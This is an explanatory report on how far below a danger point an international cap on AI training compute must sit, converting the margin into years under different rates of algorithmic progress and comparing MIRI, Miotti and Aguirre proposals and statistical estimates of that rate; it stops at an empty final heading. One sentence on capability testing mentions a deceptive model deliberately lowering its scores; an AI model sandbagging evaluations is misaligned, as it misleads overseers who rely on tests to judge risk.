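# How far below the danger point to set a cap on AI training compute

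## What the margin is and how it converts into years

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Supporters fear that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and want to stop the training runs that might produce such a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ operations. Thresholds in existing law are milder. The EU's AI Act allows training above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations but imposes duties such as notification and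 testing.

A cap on training compute has to sit below the danger point, because training methods improve and a run of the permitted size produces a more capable model each year. The margin is the gap between the cap and the danger point. It shrinks over time, so it is useful to state it as the number of years it will last.

### Training compute, and why a treaty would cap it

Training a model means repeatedly exposing it to data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Each sum or product is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data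 centres, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, about 5,300 such chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week (this report's calculation, ignoring idle time).

A ban on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what the proposers want. But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. They can estimate training compute beforehand. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation for language models, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A plan for 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens therefore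 comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, and an inspector can calculate this before training starts.

Heim and Koessler list further advantages. The companies that supply the computing power can verify how much a developer used without seeing the model's design, and a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Capability tests are less reliable because testers can hardly ever prove that an ability is absent, and a developer or a deceptive model can deliberately lower the scores.

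Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it "a very crude proxy" because compute correlates only loosely with a model's prediction error, as does prediction error with capability and capability with risk. They would mostly use thresholds to pick out models for closer inspection, then choose safeguards based on what the inspection finds. A hard cap relies on compute much more heavily than that. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that the correlation has weakened as developers get more of their gains outside the main training run. MIRI concedes much of this, but argues for counting FLOP because a treaty can enforce a FLOP limit in advance.

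The looseness that matters most for a cap is the kind that grows over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as a function of its compute budget, p = f(b), and let the function improve from year to year as researchers find better algorithms. Performance at a fixed budget then rises or, equivalently, the budget needed for a fixed performance falls, which makes a fixed cap less protective. Cheaper chips, which the paper also treats, let more developers afford a run at the cap, but the run yields the same model as before.

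Algorithmic progress is the usual name for the yearly fall in the training compute that a given capability requires. At "3× a year", the same capability takes a third as much compute after one year. The word "algorithmic" may be a little misleading, because most of the gain might come from better data, according to an opinion post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute. The definition covers both sources of gain. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a state-of-the-art image classifier in 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later, an average of about 1.7× a year (arithmetic).

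For a single improvement, as opposed to a whole year's worth, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it by a procedure:

1. Train a model without the improvement and record its score on some test.
2. Apply the improvement to a model with the same training compute and record the new score.
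3. Estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach that new score.
4. Divide this amount by the compute of the original run.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. The gain depends on the test. Teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a large increase in training compute would, but do nothing for its translation, whereas extra training compute tends to help with every task.

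### From factors of ten to years

C is the cap, and D is the danger point, meaning the training compute at which a model built with the methods of a stated date would become unacceptably dangerous. The definition needs a date because with later methods the same danger takes less compute. MIRI says plainly that nobody knows the value of D for superintelligence or for an AI that could do AI research by itself. Heim and Koessler point out that a given capability may be less risky for a society with better defences, in which case D falls more slowly than algorithmic progress alone would imply.

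The margin is the distance between C and D, in factors of ten:

m = log₁₀(D/C)

The logarithm counts the factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs), between C and D. If D is 10 times C, m is 1; if D is 100 times C, m is 2; if D is twice C, m is about 0.3. This is convenient because progress multiplies, and logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition.

Now let methods improve by a factor r every year. After one year the dangerous model takes D/r operations, after two years D/r², and after t years D/rᵗ. The cap meanwhile stays at C. The margin is gone when the falling requirement meets the cap:

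D/rᵗ = C

Rearranging gives rᵗ = D/C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × log₁₀(r) = log₁₀(D/C), and the right-hand side is m. So

t = m / log₁₀(r)

The time buffer, t, is the number of years until a run at the cap can reach the danger point. The denominator, log₁₀(r), is the number of OOMs of margin that progress uses up each year. The equation is the same if we hold D fixed and let the effective compute of a run at the cap (its actual compute times the efficiency gained since the reference date) grow by a factor of r each year.

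The table shows how many years a tenfold margin provides. All the values follow from the formula. The table includes halving times because many studies report progress in that form.

| Algorithmic progress | Time for required compute to halve | OOMs used up per year | Years bought by one factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 12 months | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 3× a year | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 2.1 |
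| 6× a year | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 20× a year | 2.8 months | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| 60× a year | 2.0 months | 1.78 | 0.56 |

The 3× row is close to Ho and colleagues' historical estimate. The Epoch AI post gives its writer's best guess as 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

If the cap is 100 times below the danger point, m is 2. Suppose C is 10²⁴ FLOP and D is 10²⁶ FLOP, where the value of D is made up. If the compute needed to train the dangerous model falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. It reaches the cap after 2/0.477 = 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, it will be 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and reach the cap after two.

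When the margin is stated only as a multiple, it is easy to miss that an error in D also changes the buffer in years. If the true danger point in the example is 10²⁵, the buffer drops from 4.2 years to 2.1 at the slower rate and from two years to one at the faster. If it is 10²⁴, there is no buffer at either rate.

The margin also starts shrinking on the date D refers to, which may be well before the cap has legal force. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. At 3× a year, that delay uses up between half an OOM and one OOM, and at 10× a year, a two-year delay would use up the whole margin in the example.

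Rearranged as m = t × log₁₀(r), the formula gives the margin needed for a buffer of t years. A ten-year buffer takes 4.8 OOMs at 3× a year and ten OOMs at 10×. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and no plausible margin covers that at such rates, so their draft also restricts research on algorithms to try to lower r. The alternative is to lower the cap over time. Heim and Koessler note that a threshold that falls at the pace of efficiency gains stays tied to one level of capability. C and D then fall together, and m stays the same.

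### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation used a single r for every year, and the statistical model of Ho and colleagues likewise treats progress as a constant exponential trend. Real improvements are uneven. The Epoch AI post, for instance, lists an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests from early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. If a gain of that size applied to the dangerous capability as well, it would take one OOM off the margin at once. The buffer ends when the product of all gains since the reference date equals D/C. A margin of two OOMs would last 3.1 years if efficiency rose 10× in the first year and 3× a year after that, compared with 4.2 years at a steady 3×.

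The formula also applies one rate to runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and makes the compute-equivalent gain a function of scale, so that if the old method needs X operations, the new one needs X/f(X). Under a cap, the danger arrives when f(D) = D/C, so the gain that matters is the one at the scale of the danger point. Nobody could lawfully measure that gain directly, because the comparison run with the old methods would exceed the cap. More hopefully, the paper argues that some methods pay off more in larger runs. Part of the historical progress may therefore have come from growth in the runs themselves, and that part would stop if runs were held at the cap. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes a related measurement problem. Algorithms seem to explain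 little of the progress when it is measured against an easy performance threshold and almost all of it against a hard one, so a rate taken from one level of capability may be wrong for another.

C is meant to be the compute that developers actually use, but there is no settled way to count it. Erben and colleagues describe two methods, one based on the chips and their running time and the other on parameters and data. People also disagree about what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while a recital of the EU AI Act includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A run that uses twice its declared compute reduces the margin by 0.3 OOM, which is 7.6 months at 3× a year and 3.6 months at 10×.

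Finally, the formula treats the approach to danger as gradual. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but Heim and Koessler note that abilities can appear in jumps, or at least seem to, since testers often give credit only for an exactly right answer. A jump in ability would make D harder to estimate, because a model slightly below the danger point might look harmless in every test its developers ran. The division of m by log₁₀(r) would still be valid.

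## What published cap proposals say about the margin

Several authors have drafted numerical caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The drafts by Andrea Miotti, MIRI and Anthony Aguirre do not specify how many years their caps should last, and give at most a hint of where the danger point is. But a cap and the reasons for it are enough to work out how much time the cap would provide at different rates of progress, and what its supporters would have to believe about the danger point.

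### The same cap in 2023 and 2025

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti wrote at the AI company Conjecture, proposes two limits. States would ban every system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could build systems between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP if they showed that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. Despite its name, the Danger Threshold is only the level at which regulation starts. Miotti calls both limits imperfect proxies and expects dangerous systems to need less compute as algorithms and prompting techniques improve, so states would review the limits at least once a year. The paper gives no reason for choosing 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵.

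MIRI proposed the same ceiling two years later. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring from 10²². Anyone planning a run between those levels would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved in writing. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats all of these numbers.

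A fixed compute cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023, so a cap as strict as Miotti's 2023 proposal would have had to be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. Even the half-year between MIRI's agreement and its summary would have used up about a quarter of an OOM of margin at 3× a year, or half an OOM at 10×.

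Compared with the largest models, though, the cap seems to have become stricter. In 2023 it was 1.3 OOMs below GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 it was 2.7 OOMs below the largest published estimate, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. This gap grew because companies trained bigger models, which doesn't make a training run at the cap any safer. The margin below the danger point can therefore shrink even as the gap grows.

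### MIRI's reasons for going low

MIRI thinks nobody can estimate the danger point, so it does not derive its cap from such an estimate. The best available tool is the scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts how prediction error will fall as compute grows. To find the danger point with it, someone would have to connect prediction error to real-world abilities, which is notoriously difficult. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that progress.

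MIRI describes its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement, is too little to train a superintelligence.

MIRI is also betting that 10²² FLOP, the monitoring level, would be too little to be dangerous even with a secret new algorithm. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in runs above that level, so a developer could use such an algorithm only in a smaller run or at a hidden site. This adds two OOMs of protection against methods invented after the agreement, or 4.2 years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, but only if the inspectors can recognise a new method.

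MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some of the abilities it worries about. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence suggested that AI was speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI still judges that today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", but it wants the cap set below them because it does not know how much further developers can safely go. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

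This is a good argument for a low cap, but not for choosing 10²⁴ over 10²³. A fixed cap also doesn't stop AI from becoming more capable while methods keep improving.

The 10²⁴ FLOP cap seems to be based more on the models that already existed. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They say this leaves "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress". Their precedents for a limit below the current maximum are the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which navies scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons.

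The gap between MIRI's cap and existing models is small. DeepSeek-V3 is 0.48 OOM above the cap, which is one year of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, is 0.7 OOM above it, or a year and a half. MIRI expects its agreement to take effect one to two years after publication, so a legal run might already produce a model as good as either of these when the ban starts. MIRI accepts this because it considers such models safe, but it leaves nearly all of the buffer in the unknown distance between those models and the danger point.

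MIRI accepts that setting the cap too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". The agreement would reduce this loss by letting people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and by letting the treaty's technical body exempt areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### Sixteen chips or sixty-four

A cap also needs a limit on how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored buildings, because an owner could use them to train a model in secret. Scher and colleagues set this limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. That many cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own them. If the chips work with 8-bit numbers and are in use half the time, 16 of them take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A two-year training run would be unprecedented, and MIRI thinks someone might notice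 it.

When MIRI announced the agreement online, a commenter objected that its limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster was too low. At half utilisation, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of the largest current runs. The commenter argued that because those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the world should allow runs with less effective compute. The limit can be 64 chips if the aim is for an unmonitored cluster to take about 50 years to match today's largest runs, assuming algorithms become ten times more efficient in the meantime.

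The commenter's arithmetic is right. On the commenter's assumptions, 64 chips perform about 10²⁴ operations a year, and a tenfold gain reduces the job to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. MIRI replied that the two sides were using different targets, 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶, which largely explained the disagreement. It also suggested assuming 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' speed and halves the commenter's times. A further reply pointed out that algorithms had improved by more than a factor of ten over the last 50 years.

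That last objection seems the strongest. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, a tenfold allowance is used up after 2.1 years, and the commenter needed it to last for 50. The owner of 64 chips could wait 5.7 years, until the job would take only 10²⁴ operations. The chips could then finish it in another year, for a total of 6.7 years.

With 16 chips and the same strategy, it would take 7.9 years. So if algorithms keep improving at the historical pace, a fourfold difference in the number of chips changes the time by only about 15 months. That difference matters far more if the agreement's research restrictions nearly halt progress. In that case a tenfold allowance might well be enough, and the choice would be between centuries and millennia. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a research ban would work, though neither side put it that way.

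On MIRI's assumptions, 64 chips would take about six months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and a secret run of six months is much easier to hide than one of two years. To keep MIRI's two-year standard with 64 chips, the cap would have to rise to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The commenter's main premise still deserves weight. If models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are safe, then the danger point with the same methods must be higher, and MIRI's own judgement of current models supports the same conclusion. This is the closest the exchange comes to evidence about the danger point, but it supports only a lower bound. A model may also become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to use it.

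### Higher ceilings

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and MIRI's strict cap is the lowest they list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for what it calls a "Compute Pause Button", sets a cap of 10²⁵. Two others, Aguirre's and a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, set it at 10²⁷, which is three orders of magnitude above the cap in Miotti's own 2023 draft.

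Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, also began with a stricter position. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he argued for stopping at about the level of the largest models of the time. GPT-4, trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, had matched typical people on many intellectual tasks, and he suggested that this number "may signify the threshold between human-competitive and super-human capability". He was not confident about this threshold. He thought people might lose control with the next generation of models or the one after, and that the race would only get harder to interrupt. His reasoning is close to MIRI's, but MIRI wants to set the cap below the frontier rather than at it.

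The two also treat progress under the cap in opposite ways. Aguirre presented it as a benefit, since better algorithms, data and training methods could let developers make considerably more capable systems from the same compute, and society would give up little. In the buffer formula, the same improvements use up the margin. Aguirre acknowledged that people might be able to build something superhuman by cleverly connecting systems under the cap, and that further limits might then be necessary.

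By 2025 the proposed cap had gone up. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the compute that goes into a model's output, with reporting from 10²⁵ FLOP. He also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. He says in a note that 10²⁷ FLOP is more than anyone had used to train a system, and that a higher or lower cap might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute.

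Aguirre can set a higher cap because he intends it only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as an earlier danger, he relies on strict legal liability for developers and on licences that they would have to earn by showing that their systems are safe. He concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI "unless it is quite low". MIRI does not plan for a similar backup. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so their danger point is probably also lower than Aguirre's.

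He notes that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that if this held for the most capable systems, a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". At that rate, after five years a run at 10²⁷ would perform as well as a run at about 10²⁹ would have at the start. His cap is adjustable, and he expects it may have to come down.

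The best argument for a high cap may be that inspectors can enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs less compute, the search for hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to break down. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

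Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need 32 years to pass 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that easier monitoring is a reason for a higher threshold, but says it chose not to give that reason much weight.

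A lower cap therefore gives more time before open progress makes training under the cap dangerous, but it is easier to break in secret. A negotiator who wanted both the extra time and a cap that is hard to break secretly would need much more intrusive inspection.

### What the numbers imply in years

MIRI's cap is 2.7 OOMs below the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 (newer models, whose developers publish no figures, may have used more). If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, a run at the cap will be as good as a run of Grok 4's size with Grok 4's methods after 5.7 years. This falls to 2.7 years at 10× a year and 1.5 years at 60×, which is slightly above the top of the range in the Epoch AI post. For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the times are 3.6 years, 1.7 years and just under one year. A cap of 10²⁷ is 0.3 OOM above Grok 4, so it would allow a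 larger run than any with a published estimate.

These times are counted from when the methods were current, so the wait before the agreement takes legal effect must be subtracted from them. The table shows how much time is left on the first day of the ban.

| Algorithmic progress | Years until a run at 10²⁴ matches Grok 4's compute | Left if the ban starts after one year | Left if the ban starts after two years |
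|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 10× a year | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 60× a year | 1.5 | 0.5 | none |

At 3× a year, the delay uses up between 18% and 35% of the distance. At 10×, it uses up between 37% and 74%. At 60×, with a two-year delay, training runs at the cap would match Grok 4 about six months before the cap became law.

Two years may be optimistic, too. MIRI's agreement dates from November 2025, so most of the first year has passed. MIRI does not expect countries to adopt the full text in one step. Its suggested path starts with a joint US-Chinese commitment not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by information sharing and advance notice of large training runs, and then limits on training. A three-year delay would use up more than half of the 2.7 OOMs at 3× a year and all of them at 10×.

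MIRI could compensate for the expected loss of margin by setting a lower cap. To start with the full 2.7 orders of magnitude after a two-year delay, the cap would have to be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP if the margin shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, or 10²² FLOP if it shrinks by a factor of 10. MIRI wants monitoring to begin at 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week.

All of these figures measure the distance to a known model, not to the danger point. They would equal the time buffer only if Grok 4 were exactly at the edge of what is acceptable. The buffer is longer if Grok 4 is well short of that edge, and shorter if some models of that size have dangerous abilities that nobody has found yet.

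We can also work backwards from a desired buffer to the danger point that a supporter of the cap has to assume. If training methods become 3× more efficient each year, a ten-year buffer requires a margin of 4.8 OOMs. With MIRI's cap, the danger point would then have to be at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the methods available when the ban begins, or about 120 times Grok 4's compute. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have to be at least 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 120,000 times Grok 4's compute. At 10× a year, the minimum danger points rise to 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP.

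## Statistical studies of past language models

Every figure given in years so far depends on r, the rate of algorithmic progress. This rate is hard to measure because developers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so a 2023 model beats a 2018 model for both reasons. Several groups have tried to separate the two effects by comparing many past models of different sizes and dates. Most of their central estimates are between 2.5× and 6× a year, but each is very uncertain.

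### How a regression separates methods from compute

The usual starting point is a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its training compute. To allow for better methods, researchers multiply compute by an efficiency factor that grows with the calendar. A simple version is

L = A / (F × rʸ)ᵏ

L is the prediction error, F is the training compute in FLOP, and y is the number of years since a reference date. The constant A sets the general level of error on a particular test. The larger the exponent k, the faster the error falls as training compute increases. The factor rʸ is the accumulated gain from better methods, so F × rʸ is effective compute.

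Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log L = log A − k × log F − (k × log r) × y

A regression estimates k by comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of compute, and k × log r by comparing models from different years that used similar amounts. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives log r. Suppose that ten times the compute lowers log₁₀ L by 0.10, and that a year's wait at constant compute lowers it by 0.05. A year of better methods then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.5, so r is about 3.2 and a tenfold margin lasts two years.

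Because the calculation divides by k, the answer is very sensitive to it. If the true k is half the fitted value and the effect of time is unchanged, progress uses up the margin twice as fast. Different estimates of k account for much of the disagreement between the studies.

### The historical baseline

Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study, collected more than 400 language models with published or newly run tests on three standard bodies of text, two of them from Wikipedia. For 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had all the information they needed. Their formula treats the size of the model and the size of its training data separately:

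L = E + A / (N × pʸ)ᵃ + B / (T × qʸ)ᵇ

N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. The term with N is the error from having too small a model, and the term with T is the error from having too little data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, though most of the fitted versions leave it out because it is hard to estimate. The yearly gains in parameter and data efficiency are p and q. Since compute is about 6 × N × T, the two gains multiply, so r = p × q. For example, if effective parameters doubled every two years and effective data every year, effective compute would double every eight months.

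"Algorithmic progress in language models" compares about 90 variants of a formula for a model's error, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. In the preferred variant, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. At that rate, each factor of ten between the cap and the danger point lasts 2.3 years, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.0 years.

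Those numbers understate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of variant. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten variants that predicted best, the central estimate barely changed (7.8 months), but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A tenfold margin would last five months at the low end and almost five years at the high end. The later Epoch AI post gives a similarly wide interval for the same study, 1.5× to 64× a year, after a recalculation with updated data.

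This is still the standard figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2–6× a year, nearly the same as Ho and colleagues' original interval.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of text. It leaves out better fine-tuning, prompting and search methods, so a margin probably shrinks faster than the estimate suggests. The study also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, but this matters little for a cap, since r covers both.

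Estimating how long a margin of four or five OOMs would last also requires extrapolating beyond the efficiency gains in the data. The fitted trend implies a total gain of about 22,000×, or 4.3 OOMs, between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000×. They think this is partly because nobody trained very large models with the old methods, so there is nothing to compare the new ones with.

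It is also unclear whether progress was steady. The study tested for changes in pace at several dates and found a pronounced speed-up only when the data were split at the start of 2017, though there were too few data to detect smaller changes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, appeared that year. The study estimates that it was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95% interval 3.3 to 46), so this one invention would have removed about 0.9 OOM from a margin, as much as nearly two years of average progress.

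### A common scale for many tests

Predicting Wikipedia text is a long way from the abilities that a cap is meant to prevent. Tests of more useful skills exist, but models soon reach the top score on each of them, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assume that

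score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. Each model has one capability and each test has one difficulty and one steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. To fix the units, the researchers give WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The original GPT-4 then comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

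The index uses no information about compute or dates, which come in only at the next stage:

capability = k × ln F + b

As before, k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers used families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. They used this to calculate b for the other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models at any given time. The yearly gain in efficiency is e to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about 6×, so a tenfold margin lasts 1.3 years.

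If a cap held compute fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, enough to cover the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years. The paper's range for the yearly rise is 0.1 to 0.5 units, which puts the time between two and ten years.

Twelve models are not many to base k on, and the results vary by model family. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. If compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, estimates of progress range from 1× to 50× a year. A tenfold margin would last indefinitely at 1×, where methods do not improve, but only seven months at 50×.

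The alternative is to fit one line through every model with a known amount of compute. This uses far more data and yields a k of 0.22 and progress of only 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the line has no term for time, so k includes some of the benefit of the methods. The researchers expect this fit to understate progress for that reason. (The Epoch AI post describes the 20× figure as the product of an alternative least-squares fit. In the paper it comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family.)

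The 6× estimate follows the most capable models, many of which ranked that high because of large training runs. If everyone had to stop at the same amount of compute, the most capable models would be the ones built with the best methods. An estimate that follows the models with the highest b may therefore be more relevant to a cap. Ho and colleagues put it at about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. At 9× a year, a tenfold margin would last about one year. Some of these models may have a high b only because they happened to do well on the tests, so this isn't clearly a better estimate.

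Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the non-profit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. They then calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed trend, subtract the growth of actual compute, and attribute the rest to better methods.

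If the time horizon doubles every seven months, effective compute would have to grow about 14× a year (calculated from the paper's rounded figures). Better methods would contribute a factor of about 3.5 to that yearly growth, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts 1.8 years, with a range from eight months to three and a half years. This estimate includes at least some post-training, and time horizon is closer than prediction error to what people worry about. But k is based on two model families, and the researchers inferred the time horizon of most of those models from other tests.

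### When compute and good methods go together

All of these studies face a problem that Ho and colleagues listed among the limitations of their 2024 paper, which is that developers don't choose the size of a training run at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could make the baseline badly wrong and that the direction of the error is hard to know.

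The formula uses a single r for everyone, which implies that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, when in reality some are ahead. Suppose the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, perhaps because strong engineering teams attract money. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to compute. The fitted k is then too high, and the estimate of progress is too low.

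The opposite is also possible. A company with much better methods than its rivals may be able to release the leading product after a modest training run, which leaves it little reason to pay for a larger one. The best methods would then be used in the smaller runs, so the estimate of k would be too low and progress would look faster than it was. Whitfill proves that the bias has these signs in a simplified case where only the amount of data limits a model, provided the negative correlation is not too strong.

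Whitfill then simulated the effect with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, setting the true growth of data efficiency at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when data size and the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. A tenfold margin that lasted about five years would appear to last 14 years in the first case and two and a half in the second. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

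The one piece of evidence about the direction of the bias comes from the exponent for data, which is around 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed and about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If bias explains the whole gap, the study overstates the growth rate by a factor of about nine. Applied to the overall rate, that factor would make a tenfold margin last about 21 years instead of 2.3. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

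Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 studies, replied in the Epoch AI post. He accepts that the assumption of equal methods is false and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that progress is several-fold a year, because different approaches and individual comparisons between old and new models all give rates of that size. This is reasonable, but the agreement between approaches is weaker support than it looks, because they all rely on past models whose developers chose how much compute to use and, by his own account, have most of their weaknesses in common.

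The two 2025 studies can be partly defended because they estimate k from families of models built with the same methods, so differences between developers can't distort it. Ho and colleagues adopted this approach for that reason. However, the result then depends on a few Llama and Qwen models.

### A re-estimate that allows for differences between developers

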